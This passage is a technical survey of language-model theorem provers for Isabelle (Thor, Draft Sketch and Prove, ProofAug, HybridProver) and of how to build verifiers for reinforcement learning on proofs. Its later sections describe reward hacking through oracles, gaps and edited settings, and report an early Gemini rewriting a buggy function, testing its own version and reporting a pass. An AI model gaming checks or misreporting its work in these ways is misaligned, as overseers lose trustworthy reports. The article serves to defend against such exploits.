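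One theorem that only Thor could prove is that removing the largest element from a nonempty weight-balanced tree, a data structure for sorted collections, reduces its size by one. The model chose induction, with a rule that follows the recursive definition of the removal function, and simplified the resulting goals. Sledgehammer then found the call `smt (z3) size_rotateR size_wbt.simps(1)`, which uses a fact about how rotating a tree affects its size, and `simp` finished the proof. External provers rarely find inductions, so Sledgehammer alone had little chance of proving the theorem. Without Sledgehammer, the model would have had to name both facts in the `smt` call.

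### Results on PISA

Jiang and colleagues used all of Isabelle's own library for training and randomly split the AFP's theorems into 95% for training, 1% for validation and 4% for testing. They evaluated Thor on 3,000 of the test theorems according to the paper, or 1,000 according to the poster. The language model in the table has the same configuration as Thor's but cannot call Sledgehammer.

| Method | Theorems proved |
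|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% |
| LISA | 33.2% |
| Language model alone | 39.0% |
| Language model or Sledgehammer | 48.8% |
| Thor | 57.0% |

The fourth row covers theorems that at least one of the two methods proved on its own. These figures imply that both methods proved about 16% of the theorems, only Sledgehammer proved another 10%, and only the model proved another 23%. Thor's success rate was 8.2 percentage points higher than the two methods' combined rate, a difference of about 246 theorems, whose proofs needed steps from both.

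Combining the language model and Sledgehammer within one proof was more effective than running them separately, and Thor's advantage did not come from having more time. Sledgehammer had 120 seconds per theorem when it ran alone, so if the language model had the same 500-second limit as Thor, the two separate runs had 620 seconds in total.

Sledgehammer's 25.7% is lower than the 48% in the Judgement Day study, where many of the goals were small steps inside existing proofs. On PISA, Sledgehammer had to prove each theorem directly from its statement.

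Because the group divided the AFP by theorem, a test theorem can come from the same development as many training theorems, and its proof may resemble theirs. The model's pretraining data may also have included copies of Isabelle theories from GitHub. Both effects would raise the scores of Thor and the plain language model, so they matter more for the absolute scores than for the comparison.

Jiang and colleagues also counted the facts used in each proof that the systems found. Thor and the language model did about equally well on proofs that used at most one fact. Thor found several times as many proofs that used two or more facts as the language model did, as one would expect if Sledgehammer made up for the model's difficulty with names.

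In another version, the group left the training data unchanged, so the model still learned to write full `metis` and `smt` lines. Whenever it generated a line with one of the three keywords, the system ignored the facts in that line and called Sledgehammer. Its success rate was 55.4%, only 1.6 points below Thor's. Most of the gain over the language model therefore came from calling Sledgehammer during the search, and the hammer token added little. Leaving the previous proof step out of the model's input reduced the success rate more, to 53.6%.

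Thor's 57.0% was the best published result on PISA in 2022, but later systems have scored higher. *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.1% with one attempt per theorem and 79.2% with eight.

### Results on miniF2F

The group also tested Thor on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 high school competition problems stated in several proof assistants and split evenly into validation and test sets.

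| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| Language model alone | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| Language model or Sledgehammer | 27.1% | 27.5% |
| Thor | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| Expert iteration, in Lean | 33.6% | 29.6% |

Polu and colleagues had set the previous record of 29.6% on the test problems with expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly trains on proofs it has found itself. Thor beat this by 0.3 points, which is less than one problem out of 244, and scored more than five points lower on the validation problems. The two systems also worked in different proof assistants, with different libraries and built-in methods, so the results show at most that they were about equally good.

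However, Thor took less human work and computation to build. Jiang and colleagues estimate that expert iteration on the same scale for Isabelle would have taken 100 hours of human work to formalise problems and 500 hours on Google's TPUs. They also point out that Thor could be combined with expert iteration.

The gain over running the model and Sledgehammer separately was 2.4 points, or about six problems, which was smaller than on PISA. Competition problems often need an idea that is not in the problem statement, such as a substitution or an intermediate inequality, and Sledgehammer can help only once the model has supplied it. Later in 2022, Draft, Sketch, and Prove instead had a model outline the whole argument first.

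In a separate paper, Jiang, Li and colleagues gave an existing neural prover more problems to learn from by having a language model translate competition problems from ordinary mathematical language into Isabelle. The language model translated 25.3% of them perfectly. After training on the translated statements, the prover solved 35.2% of the problems in miniF2F.

### What a successful hammer call means

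The trusted computing base is not supposed to include the language model or the external automated theorem provers (ATPs). Jiang and colleagues describe ATPs as "relevance filters of premises rather than trusted oracles". A hammer call proves a goal only once Isabelle has run the line that Sledgehammer returns, so a bad suggestion from the model or an unsound ATP proof should only waste time.

The paper does not explain how PISA obtains this line or confirms that it works. One safe design would be to send the line back to Isabelle as an ordinary proof step and continue only if Isabelle accepts it. A program that relied on Sledgehammer's message alone could accept a line that does not work, because Sledgehammer sometimes prints a `metis` call even when every method has failed in preplay.

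The four example proofs in the paper's appendix contain explicit Isabelle lines, such as the `smt` call for weight-balanced trees, and no hammer tokens. Anyone with Z3 and the right versions of Isabelle and the AFP can rerun them without Thor. Jiang and colleagues say they mostly used Sledgehammer's default settings and do not mention `smt_oracle`. The AFP bans that setting, so the theories Thor loaded for the PISA tests are unlikely to have turned it on.

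A failed hammer call gives Thor very little information about the goal. The goal may be false, the external provers may have run out of time, or one of them may have found a proof that Isabelle could not rebuild. The last case was probably rare, because Thor used Isabelle2021, and Schurr and colleagues had measured low failure rates with that version's `smt` improvements. Such a failure can still be a bigger problem for Thor than for a person, who sees which facts the prover used and can try to finish the proof by hand. As Jiang and colleagues describe Thor, the model receives only proof states and earlier steps, so it cannot use those facts in its next attempt.

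## Draft, Sketch, and Prove and later systems, 2022 to 2026

Thor chooses one proof step at a time, without a plan for the whole argument. Mathematicians usually have a plan before they open a proof assistant, because they have already proved the theorem on paper. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), four of whom had worked on Thor, built a system that also starts with an informal proof as its plan. A language model rewrites this proof as an outline in Isabelle, and Sledgehammer fills in the details.

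### Three stages

The system receives each problem both as ordinary mathematical text and as a formal Isabelle statement. In the drafting stage, a person or a language model writes an informal proof. Nobody checks this draft, because it only has to be useful for the next stage.

In the sketching stage, a language model turns the draft into a sketch, an Isar proof that states the intermediate claims formally but leaves gaps where their justifications belong. The model's input includes three worked examples of the format. In these examples, comments repeat parts of the informal proof just before the Isabelle lines that express them, and the model learns to do the same.

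In the proving stage, a program tries to close every gap. It first tries 11 Isabelle methods for up to 10 seconds each: `auto`, `simp`, `blast`, `fastforce`, `force`, `eval`, `presburger`, `sos`, `arith`, `linarith`, and `auto` with extra rules for fractions. (`sos` proves inequalities by writing polynomials as sums of squares.) If they all fail, the program calls Sledgehammer with a 120-second limit. If any gap stays open, the whole sketch fails.

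### An olympiad problem

The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is irreducible for every natural number n. In Isabelle, the statement is that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the two numbers is 1. Minerva, Google's language model for mathematics, drafted a proof with Euclid's algorithm:

21n + 4 = 1 · (14n + 3) + 7n + 1
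14n + 3 = 2 · (7n + 1) + 1

Replacing the larger number by its remainder doesn't change the gcd, so the answer is the gcd of 7n + 1 and 1, which is 1. OpenAI's model Codex turned this draft into the following sketch, shown here without its comments:

```
theorem imo_1959_p1:
  fixes n :: nat
  shows "gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1"
proof -
  have c0: "21*n + 4 = 1*(14*n + 3) + 7*n + 1"         (gap 1)
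  have c1: "14*n + 3 = 2*(7*n + 1) + 1" using c0       (gap 2)
  then have "gcd (7*n + 1) 1 = 1" using c1             (gap 3)
  then have "gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1" using c1   (gap 4)
  then show ?thesis using c1                           (gap 5)
qed
```

The method `auto` closed the first three gaps, which need only simple algebra and the fact that the gcd of any number and 1 is 1. Gap 4 is harder because the prover has to connect the two equations to the gcd. The program calls Sledgehammer only after the 11 methods fail, so they must have failed here. Sledgehammer found an `smt (z3)` call with 12 facts, including `c0` and the library fact `gcd_add_mult` (adding a multiple of one number to the other leaves their gcd unchanged). Gap 5 only repeats the previous line, and `blast` closed it.

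As with Thor's proofs, anyone with Z3 can rerun the result without a language model. The system did not solve this problem when it started from a human proof. Jiang and colleagues suspect that human proofs can leave gaps too large for the automated provers.

### The experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on miniF2F, with up to 100 sketches per problem. Codex wrote either 100 different sketches of one human draft or one sketch for each of 100 drafts by a language model. That model was Codex itself or a version of Minerva with 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters. The three examples for each sketch came from a pool of 20 that the team had written by hand.

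| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| Sledgehammer with the 11 methods | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| Thor | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| Thor, trained further on translated problems | 37.3% | 35.2% |
| Sketches from Codex's drafts | 40.6% | 35.3% |
| Sketches from Minerva's drafts (8 billion) | 40.6% | 35.3% |
| Sketches from Minerva's drafts (62 billion) | 43.9% | 37.7% |
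| Sketches from Minerva's drafts (540 billion) | 42.6% | 38.9% |
| Sketches from human drafts | 42.6% | 39.3% |

The 11 methods alone doubled Sledgehammer's success rate on the test problems, so a fair measure of the sketches' contribution is the rise from 20.9% to 39.3%, or about 45 more problems out of 244.

Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using human drafts throughout. The test score fell to 36.5% without the comments and to 34.0% without any informal proof. Replacing the example sketches with complete proofs, so that Codex had to justify every step itself, caused the largest drop, to 30.3%. This version solved 154 problems across both sets, compared with 200 for the full system. Codex thus solved many of these problems without Sledgehammer and scored slightly higher than the original Thor.

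A flawed draft could still lead to a successful formal proof. Jiang and colleagues examined 50 Minerva drafts that had led to successful proofs. They judged 29 to be entirely correct, while 16 contained a clear mistake and 5 were nonsense that only rephrased the conclusion. For 13 of the 21 flawed drafts, the automated provers found a proof mostly without the draft's help. For the other 8, Codex left out the wrong steps or corrected them. Isabelle checked the formal statement and its proof, but not the informal argument that a reader might see next to them.

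### What `eval` means for the results

Jiang and colleagues counted a proof as valid if Isabelle accepted it and it contained neither `sorry` nor `oops`, which abandons a proof. They write that every theorem must pass the kernel before the proof assistant recognises it. The method `eval`, sixth on their list, is an exception because it runs generated code and returns the result through an oracle.

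For example, the claim that the gcd of 180 and 168 is 12 has a one-line proof, `by eval`. *ProofAug* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this claim to illustrate a problem that Isabelle can prove easily while a detailed sketch fails. A search for `sorry` and `oops` finds nothing in the proof, and Isabelle reports no error, but the theorem has an oracle tag. So does any theorem with a longer proof in which `eval` closes even one gap.

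The published success rates therefore count every proof that Isabelle accepted, including any that the kernel did not fully check because they used `eval`. There are probably few of these, because `eval` can only prove statements that Isabelle can compute, which rules out most claims about an arbitrary n. Replacing `eval` with `code_simp` would make the kernel check these proofs in full.

*Decomposing the Enigma* (Zhao, Li and Kong, 2023) used the same 11 methods as Draft, Sketch, and Prove, and the same search for `sorry` and `oops`. Liu and colleagues changed the list of methods slightly but kept `eval`.

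### Making the gaps easier to close

A sketch is only useful if its gaps are small enough for the automated provers. Liu and colleagues give an example with a gap that was too large, in a proof that a² mod 3 is 0 or 1 for every integer a. The sketch's first step is that a mod 3 is 0, 1 or 2, and its second is that a² mod 3 equals (a mod 3)² mod 3. A person would finish by squaring 0, 1 and 2, but Sledgehammer found no proof of this last step.

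Zhao and colleagues addressed this by replacing the informal proofs in the model's input examples with lists of subgoals. They refined the lists over 15 rounds, using ChatGPT to write subgoals and the proof assistant to test whether each one could be reached from those before it. They also trained a second model to choose the examples and their order, since the input had room for only about five on average. The system proved 38.5% of the miniF2F test problems with neither change, 44.3% with the subgoals alone, and 45.5% with both, so the subgoals accounted for most of the gain. It used Sledgehammer in the same way as before, but on easier goals.

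ProofAug instead sets the size of the gaps after the model, DeepSeek-Math with 7 billion parameters, has written a complete proof. The system runs this proof in Isabelle. Where a justification fails, the system replaces it with `sorry` and continues. If an error occurs elsewhere, such as in the syntax, it replaces the whole surrounding `proof … qed` block. The result is an outline in which everything except the `sorry` steps works.

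The system then tries to close each `sorry` with standard methods and Sledgehammer. When this fails, it deletes the block containing the `sorry` and tries to prove that block's goal directly. In the gcd example, it could discard an unusable argument about divisors and prove the theorem with `eval`. If nothing the model wrote is usable, the system still tries Sledgehammer on the original statement.

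Liu and colleagues compared this with the earlier approach, using the same model for both:

| Attempts per problem | Draft, Sketch, and Prove | ProofAug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| 10 | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| 100 | 49.2% | 52.5% |

The advantage shrinks with more attempts, presumably because at least one of many sketches is likely to have suitable gaps anyway. Liu and colleagues reached 61.9% by combining several versions of the prompt and the method over about 1,400 attempts per problem.

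Liu and colleagues' version of Draft, Sketch, and Prove scored 49.2% with 100 attempts, compared with the published 39.3% for the original. They attribute the gain to changes in the model, prompts and Isabelle set-up. They found that the original code had stopped Sledgehammer after about 35 seconds instead of the intended 120, apparently because of a bug. The code also requested cvc5 instead of CVC4. It is unclear how much of the gain came from fixing these problems, but the original score probably understates what the method could do.

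Liu and colleagues warn that reproducing their results requires the same type of processor. They verified their proofs again in Isabelle and note that reconstructed proofs sometimes fail because `smt` or `metis` runs out of time, but that this "does not mean that the theorems are not proved". If the proof had worked in an earlier run, the kernel had already created the theorem, and the failure only shows that the proof is hard to reproduce. If reconstruction never worked, the only evidence for the theorem is an external prover's answer. Their wording does not make clear which case they mean.

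### Better fact selection and whole proofs

Magnushammer, a system by Maciej Mikuła and colleagues, replaces Sledgehammer's premise selection with a language model. Through contrastive training, the model learns to represent a goal and the facts that help prove it as similar vectors. For a new goal, it can then look for the facts with the most similar vectors. According to Liu and colleagues, Magnushammer proves 34.0% of the miniF2F problems by itself, compared with 20.9% for Sledgehammer with the standard methods.

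The gain was similar on PISA, the benchmark from the AFP. *IsaMini* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thor reached 71.0% there with Magnushammer, 14 points more than with Sledgehammer.

Baldur, by Emily First and colleagues, fine-tunes Minerva to write a whole Isabelle proof at once, including the names of the facts, rather than calling Sledgehammer to find them. If the proof fails, another model uses Isabelle's error message to try to repair the proof. But Xu and colleagues report that Baldur's best result on PISA, 65.7% with 64 attempts, came from combining it with Thor, which calls Sledgehammer.

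Xu and colleagues measured how much a hammer contributes when the model stays the same. Their proof language, MiniLang, has far fewer commands than Isar, and the proof of every subgoal ends with a call to an improved version of Sledgehammer. The model can suggest facts to use or avoid, but these are only hints, so naming a nonexistent fact does no harm. The system simplifies the goal with `auto` before each call and runs `fastforce` alongside the external provers.

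They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four versions of the data and gave it one attempt per theorem:

| Language | Without the hammer | With the hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Isar | 40.2% | 63.9% |
| MiniLang | 35.5% | 69.1% |

With Isar, the hammer added almost 24 points. The new language, MiniLang, helped only when the hammer was on. It applies each method to one subgoal at a time, so without the hammer the model had to keep track of how many subgoals were left. This caused many failures, whereas in Isar the model could end with `auto`, which might solve all of them.

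Every subgoal in a MiniLang proof ends with a hammer call. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the proof text therefore contains only claims and hints, rather than lines such as `metis` calls, so rerunning the proof means repeating the search. They say that this creates no new threat to soundness compared with Isar.

### HybridProver and current miniF2F results

In *HybridProver*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a score of 73.8% on the miniF2F test problems, the highest among the Isabelle systems they compare. They trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-Coder, one to write whole Isar proofs and the other to write single proof steps.

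For each theorem, the first model writes 128 proofs. If Isabelle accepts none of them, the system turns the failed proofs into sketches, much as ProofAug does. It tests the proof of each subgoal separately, with `sorry` in place of the others, and keeps those that work. The second model and Sledgehammer then try to close the remaining gaps in parallel, and Isabelle checks the completed proof.

Hu and colleagues also tested parts of the system:

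| Version | Test problems proved |
|---|---|
| Single steps only | 39.3% |
| Whole proofs only | 45.9% |
| Either of the two | 49.6% |
| Repairing failed proofs with single steps | 71.3% |
| Full system, with Sledgehammer | 73.8% |

Repairing failed proofs helped by far the most. Sledgehammer added only 2.5 points, or about six problems, which suggests that the trained model could already close most of the gaps that Sledgehammer can. The model may have learned to do this partly from Sledgehammer, since its training data includes AFP proofs with `metis` calls that Sledgehammer generated.

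This is consistent with the 24-point gain that Xu and colleagues measured, because the two benchmarks require different skills. A PISA theorem often depends on facts from its own development, which a model has trouble naming. Hu and colleagues found that most miniF2F problems need no such facts. When they trained their model to select relevant facts, errors from undefined facts fell by around half, but the miniF2F score did not improve.

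When Hu and colleagues tested sketches without detailed proof steps, up to 90% passed. This is encouraging for the structure of the proofs, but gives little evidence that the intermediate claims are true, because `sorry` also accepts false claims.

The models were also trained with reinforcement learning, with rewards based on Isabelle's check of their output. A proof that passed received the highest reward, a partly correct one received less, and text that Isabelle rejected as invalid received nothing. Hu and colleagues added penalties for placeholders such as `sorry` and for trivial output. As described, the reward doesn't distinguish a proof by `eval` from one that the kernel checked completely.

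The table shows how Isabelle results on the miniF2F test problems have changed since Draft, Sketch, and Prove. It includes three systems that Liu and colleagues also compare. LEGO-Prover collects lemmas it has proved and reuses them, Lyra gives the model the errors from its previous attempt, and SubgoalXL trains a model on proofs divided into subgoals.

| System | Language model | Test problems proved |
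|---|---|---|
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove | Codex | 39.3% |
| Subgoal-based examples | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 45.5% |
| LEGO-Prover | GPT models | 50.0% |
| Lyra | GPT-4 | 51.2% |
| SubgoalXL | Llama, 8 billion | 56.1% |
| ProofAug | DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 61.9% |
| HybridProver | Qwen-Coder, 7 billion | 73.8% |

The systems used very different amounts of computation. Draft, Sketch, and Prove made 100 attempts per problem, and SubgoalXL made 16,384. HybridProver's full evaluation took nearly 10,000 hours of processor time, or about 41 hours per problem.

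### Comparing Isabelle and Lean scores

Most recent work on machine-written proofs uses Lean. Lean systems also score higher on miniF2F, and Xu and colleagues put the best result at almost 90% in 2025, from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the gap between 73.8% and almost 90% doesn't show how the models compare, or which proof assistant suits them better.

Scores in Isabelle and Lean depend on different automation. In Isabelle, a program with no language model can prove 20.9% of the test problems. A model that writes sketches can leave a difficult step to Sledgehammer, whereas a model for Lean has to write more of the details itself because, according to Xu and colleagues, Lean's hammers were not yet ready or stable in 2025. If two equally capable models scored 64% in Isabelle and 40% in Lean, the difference would be no larger than the one Xu and colleagues found on PISA by switching the hammer on.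 If the scores were equal, the Lean model could be the stronger one.

Counting attempts doesn't correct for differences in proof-search time. In Draft, Sketch, and Prove, one query to Codex produces a sketch with several gaps, and each gap can take up to 230 seconds of proof search (11 methods at 10 seconds each, then 120 seconds of Sledgehammer). A Lean system that checks one complete proof per query may use far less time for the same number of attempts.

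Jiang et al. and Zhao et al. therefore treated Lean results as not directly comparable. Jiang et al. mentioned HyperTree Proof Search, a Lean system, but left it out of their main table. It solved 41.0% of the test problems in 2022, slightly more than their own system.

The problem statements also differ, because the Isabelle version of miniF2F that most studies use has mistakes. Some statements have wrong numbers or variable names and can't be proved. Others use natural numbers where integers are needed. Subtraction on Isabelle's natural numbers never goes below zero (2 − 3 is 0), so these statements may be false or express a different problem from the original. Liu and colleagues think such errors may be one reason Isabelle systems have fallen behind. After they corrected the statements and made more attempts, ProofAug's score rose from 61.9% to 66.0%.

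A fairer comparison would train the same model for both proof assistants on equivalent statements, with and without automation. ProofAug comes closest, since Liu and colleagues also built a Lean version that closes gaps with Lean's own methods. It raised a small Lean model's score from 44.3% to 50.4% with one attempt per problem, a gain of 6.1 points compared with 7.8 in Isabelle. But the two experiments used different models, so they show only that this kind of repair helps in both systems.

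### Isabelle's position in 2026

The largest machine-written proofs of 2026 are in Lean, and Isabelle now has a smaller role in this research. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, only 8 of 58 recent papers on language models for theorem proving used Isabelle. Researchers who had moved to Lean gave them two reasons. Isabelle had no good interface for running many proof attempts at once, and models find Isar hard to write because it has many connecting words and several ways to express the same step. SubgoalXL's developers, for instance, classified 76% of its failures as syntax errors.

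Besides Sledgehammer, Isabelle still has the advantage of a larger and more varied collection of proofs. Xu and colleagues count about 356,000 proofs and 5.4 million lines of text in its standard library and the Archive of Formal Proofs, while Lean's main library has about 1.2 million lines. Isabelle's collection also covers more software and security than Lean's, which is almost entirely mathematics.

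Two systems from 2026 use Isabelle for this kind of verification and call Sledgehammer mainly when their models fail. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a search that builds proofs step by step. If the search fails, the system ranks the unfinished proof states and gives the most promising ones to Sledgehammer. Sledgehammer performs poorly on the original goals but can sometimes finish a proof once the search has simplified the goal.

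*IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a tool for verifying consensus protocols, which computers in a network use to agree on shared data. When a proof fails, the tool tries Sledgehammer before querying the language model again. It also uses Sledgehammer to check calls to methods such as `metis` and `blast` when they seem to be delaying a build.

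## What a check on machine-written Isabelle proofs must test

Hu and colleagues trained their models partly on whether Isabelle accepted each proof, a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model makes many attempts at each problem, a program called the verifier scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

The verifier can reject a correct proof, for example because reconstruction times out, or accept a proof of something false, for example because a setting makes Isabelle trust a solver's result without checking it. A person who meets one of these errors can look into it, but a training run may repeat it thousands of times and adjust the model to fit it.

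### Correct proofs that earn nothing

Reconstruction rarely fails on any one goal, but a long proof has many goals. If each of ten calls has a 1% chance of timing out, the whole proof has a 9.6% chance of failing (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, so a single failure can be penalised heavily. Suppose a model writes eight correct proofs, and seven earn a reward of 1 but one times out and earns 0. The average is 7/8. Each accepted proof is 1/8 above the average and the rejected one is 7/8 below it, so training discourages the rejected proof seven times as strongly as it encourages each of the others.

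Whether a proof finishes within a time limit in Isabelle also depends on what else the computer is doing. In April 2026 Paulson again proposed a time limit for individual proof methods, to help developers find slow steps. He argued that it was harmless because it could only make a proof fail. Makarius (2026) replied that Isabelle has "fundamental problems with ML timeouts", which he attributed to multithreading and garbage collection. Paulson's argument holds for a developer looking for slow steps, but in training, a correct proof that times out gets the wrong score.

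Software updates can also push a proof past its time limit. In the same mailing-list archive as Stevens's message of July 2026, Makarius announced that Poly/ML could now use 32 GiB of memory instead of 16 in its usual mode. Very large sessions ran 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast, but average ones ran at 90 to 95% of their previous speed. At that slower speed, a proof that used to take 29 seconds would take between 30.5 and 32 seconds and fail under a 30-second limit.

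Stevens's message concerns proofs that work inside Isabelle but fail once Isabelle prints them as text. In some terms with an unused variable, Isabelle printed an internal name, `uu_`, which it could not read back. This affected the Isar proofs that Sledgehammer generates. The second release candidate of Isabelle2026 prints such terms more reliably, according to Makarius's notes.

False rejections cannot put a false theorem into a library, and a mild preference for fast proofs may even be useful. False rejections do more harm when they affect a whole subject. Isabelle cannot replay floating-point reasoning from SMT solvers, so a model that depends on replay would get little reward for true lemmas in that area, even when its approach was good. A pipeline can record ordinary timeouts separately from other errors, rerun those proofs on an idle machine, and leave out of training any whose result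 is still unclear.

### False goals that earn a reward

A model in training tries to prove many false goals. Some are intermediate claims it writes in its own proof sketches, and others are problems that were translated wrongly into Isabelle, including some in miniF2F. If Isabelle accepts a solver's answer without replay, a wrong "unsat" on such a goal earns the model a reward.

A small calculation shows why the number of attempts matters. The error rate in it is purely illustrative. If the solver wrongly answers "unsat" on a fraction e of false goals, N attempts on such goals produce on average N × e false rewards. The chance of at least one is

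1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

If e is 1 in 100,000, an engineer who tries 1,000 false goals has a 1% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. After 100,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and ten million attempts produce about 100 false rewards.

The formula treats errors as independent, but they are not. A solver usually gives the same answer to the same goal, so repeating a goal adds little. Errors also cluster around particular features. For instance, if floating-point numbers were translated directly, a solver would "prove" every goal that relied on all NaNs being equal. A model that often wrote such goals would have an error rate close to 1 on them.

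Another invented example shows how training can affect a cluster of this kind. At first, 1 in 10,000 of a model's attempts has a feature that always makes the verifier wrongly accept it. The verifier accepts 20% of the other attempts, and all those it accepts are correct. After each round, training scales each kind's share of attempts in proportion to how often that kind earned a reward.

| Training round | Attempts with the feature | Accepted | Correct |
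|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| 6 | 61% | 69% | 7.8% |

The faulty attempts succeed five times as often as the others, so their odds grow fivefold in each round. Little seems to change in the first few rounds. By the sixth, the measured success rate has more than tripled, while the real success rate has fallen by more than half.

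Real training also improves the honest attempts, which the example leaves out. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a condition that covers both effects. Let p be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of correct attempts is then p(1 − q), and it falls when

p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ,

where a dot marks the rate of change. In words, the correct share falls when the shift towards wrong answers outweighs the gain from more acceptances. In the paper's simulations of a simple learning problem, two runs could start with the same p and q and still end differently. In one, correctness rose briefly and then declined. In the other, which differed only in the kind of attempts that the verifier rejected, it kept rising. A low error rate at the start of training is therefore weak evidence about the end.

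A pipeline that saves proved lemmas for later use can also go on rewarding proofs that depend on a single false one.

### How much of the file the model writes

In a step-by-step system such as Thor, the surrounding program loads the theory, states the theorem and sets the options. The model supplies only proof steps, and the program can check each step against a list of permitted methods before running it. The list must also cover options, because Isabelle allows them to be set within a proof, as in `using [[smt_oracle]]`.

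A model that writes a whole theory file can change settings and notation, add axioms, register oracles and run ML programs. It may do some of this without anything like an intention to cheat. When the `smt` method stops because Isabelle has no proof replay for the solver, the error message includes advice to declare `smt_oracle`. A model trained to repair proofs from error messages might follow that advice and be rewarded for the repaired proof.

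One precaution is to keep the problem and the final check in files that the model cannot edit:

```
theory Problem imports Main begin
definition goal :: bool where
  "goal ⟷ (∀a b c :: nat. a ≤ b ⟶ b ≤ c ⟶ a ≤ c)"
end

theory Answer imports Problem begin
  (* the model's text, ending in a lemma  answer: goal *)
end

theory Check imports Answer begin
lemma checked: "Problem.goal" by (rule answer)
thm_oracles checked
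end
```

If the model proves an easier statement under the name `answer`, the proof of `checked` fails. A stricter checker also compares the internal form of the final theorem with one it saved before loading `Answer`, in case the model's file has changed how Isabelle reads formulas. The checker should reject ML code in a theory, because such code can do anything an ordinary program can, or at least run the build in an isolated environment.

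Models sometimes replace a problem with an easier one. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how an early version of Google's Gemini was asked to test a sorting function containing a deliberate mistake. Gemini rewrote the function correctly, tested its own version and reported that the test had passed.

Comparing statements does not reveal an error in the original statement. If someone has translated a problem into Isabelle incorrectly, a valid proof of the wrong theorem still earns a reward.

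### Run the final text in a fresh build

The first check is to save the proof as text and build it from scratch with `isabelle build`. An interactive session is a poor substitute, as Weisberger (2022), in *qed succeeds in Isar proof with error*, discovered with a false theorem:

```
theorem contradiction: "n = Suc n"
proof (induction n)
  case 0
  then show ?case by auto
next
  case (Suc n)
  then show ?case by auto
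qed
```

In an attempted proof that n equals n + 1, the first case would require 0 = 1, and Isabelle marked it as an error. Yet at `qed` the output panel showed the theorem as usual, and the command `thm` printed it too. Mathias Fleury explained that Isabelle provisionally treats earlier steps as successful so that it can check proofs in parallel. A program that read only the last message would have rewarded this proof, but `isabelle build` fails on the same file.

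A fresh build also catches text that Isabelle cannot read back, proofs that depend on something left over from an earlier attempt, and Sledgehammer suggestions that have not been run. It does not catch proofs that Isabelle accepts on trust. Building every attempt is slow, so a pipeline can use an interactive session to discard obvious failures and build only the proofs that would otherwise earn a reward.

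### Confirm that no gap remains

By default, `isabelle build` should also reject `sorry`, but Isabelle2025-1, released in December 2025, accepted it. Makarius (2026) explains in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* that this happened because a default option made Isabelle treat commands in a build as interactive. The developers replaced the release about a month later, in January. Anyone still using Isabelle2025-1 can restore the right behaviour by setting `show_results=false`, but Makarius recommends the newer version.

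During that month, a pipeline that relied on a successful build would have rewarded an empty proof. Searching the text for `sorry` would have caught the simplest cases, but it misses a gap in an imported lemma. Isabelle has an ML function that follows the dependencies of a theorem and looks for the tag of `sorry`. The checker can call it in its own file:

```
ML ‹
  if Thm_Deps.has_skip_proof [@{thm checked}]
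  then error "This proof has a gap" else ()
›
```

This test finds gaps in any proof the theorem depends on, but it misses solver answers accepted on trust because they have different tags. It can also raise false alarms when `quick_and_dirty` is on, because Isabelle then skips some internal proofs. The checker should therefore turn the option off for every theory it builds, including imported ones.

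### List the oracles and allow only named ones

The command `thm_oracles` lists the remaining tags, including those from `eval` and from solvers in `smt_oracle` mode. The checker has to run it on the final theorem, in a file the model did not write, and compare the result with a list of permitted oracles.

If a reward is supposed to mean "the kernel checked this proof", the list of permitted oracles is empty. Someone willing to trust Isabelle's code generator can add the oracle behind `eval`. A list of forbidden oracles is less safe because a theory can register an oracle under a new name, and a later version of Isabelle may include one the checker's author doesn't know about. With a list of permitted oracles, the checker rejects a proof that uses an unfamiliar one, and a person can then look into it.

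A theorem can be true even if its tag is grounds for rejection. Before rejecting it, the pipeline can turn `smt_oracle` off, or replace `eval` with `code_simp`, and try again. If that works, the proof gets the usual reward.

`thm_oracles` does not list axioms, so they need a separate check. The simplest rule is to reject any model-written file that adds an axiom. Neither check can detect a mistake in the permitted oracles, the kernel or Poly/ML.

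The Archive of Formal Proofs bans `sorry` and `smt_oracle`, tells authors to test their entries with `isabelle build`, and requires proofs that call the counterexample finders Nitpick or Quickcheck to specify the expected outcome. Referees then read the submission. A training pipeline has no referees, and the published rules do not require a list of oracles, so a pipeline that only copied these rules would miss proofs that use the `eval` oracle.

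### Fix versions and time limits

A checker should record the exact versions of Isabelle, the AFP and every solver, along with the processor, the number of parallel jobs and the time limits. Even the order in which Isabelle merges rules has affected whether an `smt` proof replays. Isabelle2026 includes a retuned Metis and several late changes to Sledgehammer, so the same model may score differently in November 2026 than in September.

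Keeping software versions fixed mainly prevents false rejections and makes scores comparable. It does not make an untrustworthy answer more trustworthy, because a solver with a bug will repeat the same error. Processor load still affects running times, so the time limits need some slack. The AFP sets limits for whole sessions in multiples of five minutes and asks authors to add a comment to any step that takes longer than about a minute. Limits that generous would take a lot of computing time if applied to every attempt in training, but they are practical for a second run of proofs that narrowly timed out.

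### What changed in Isabelle2026's kernel

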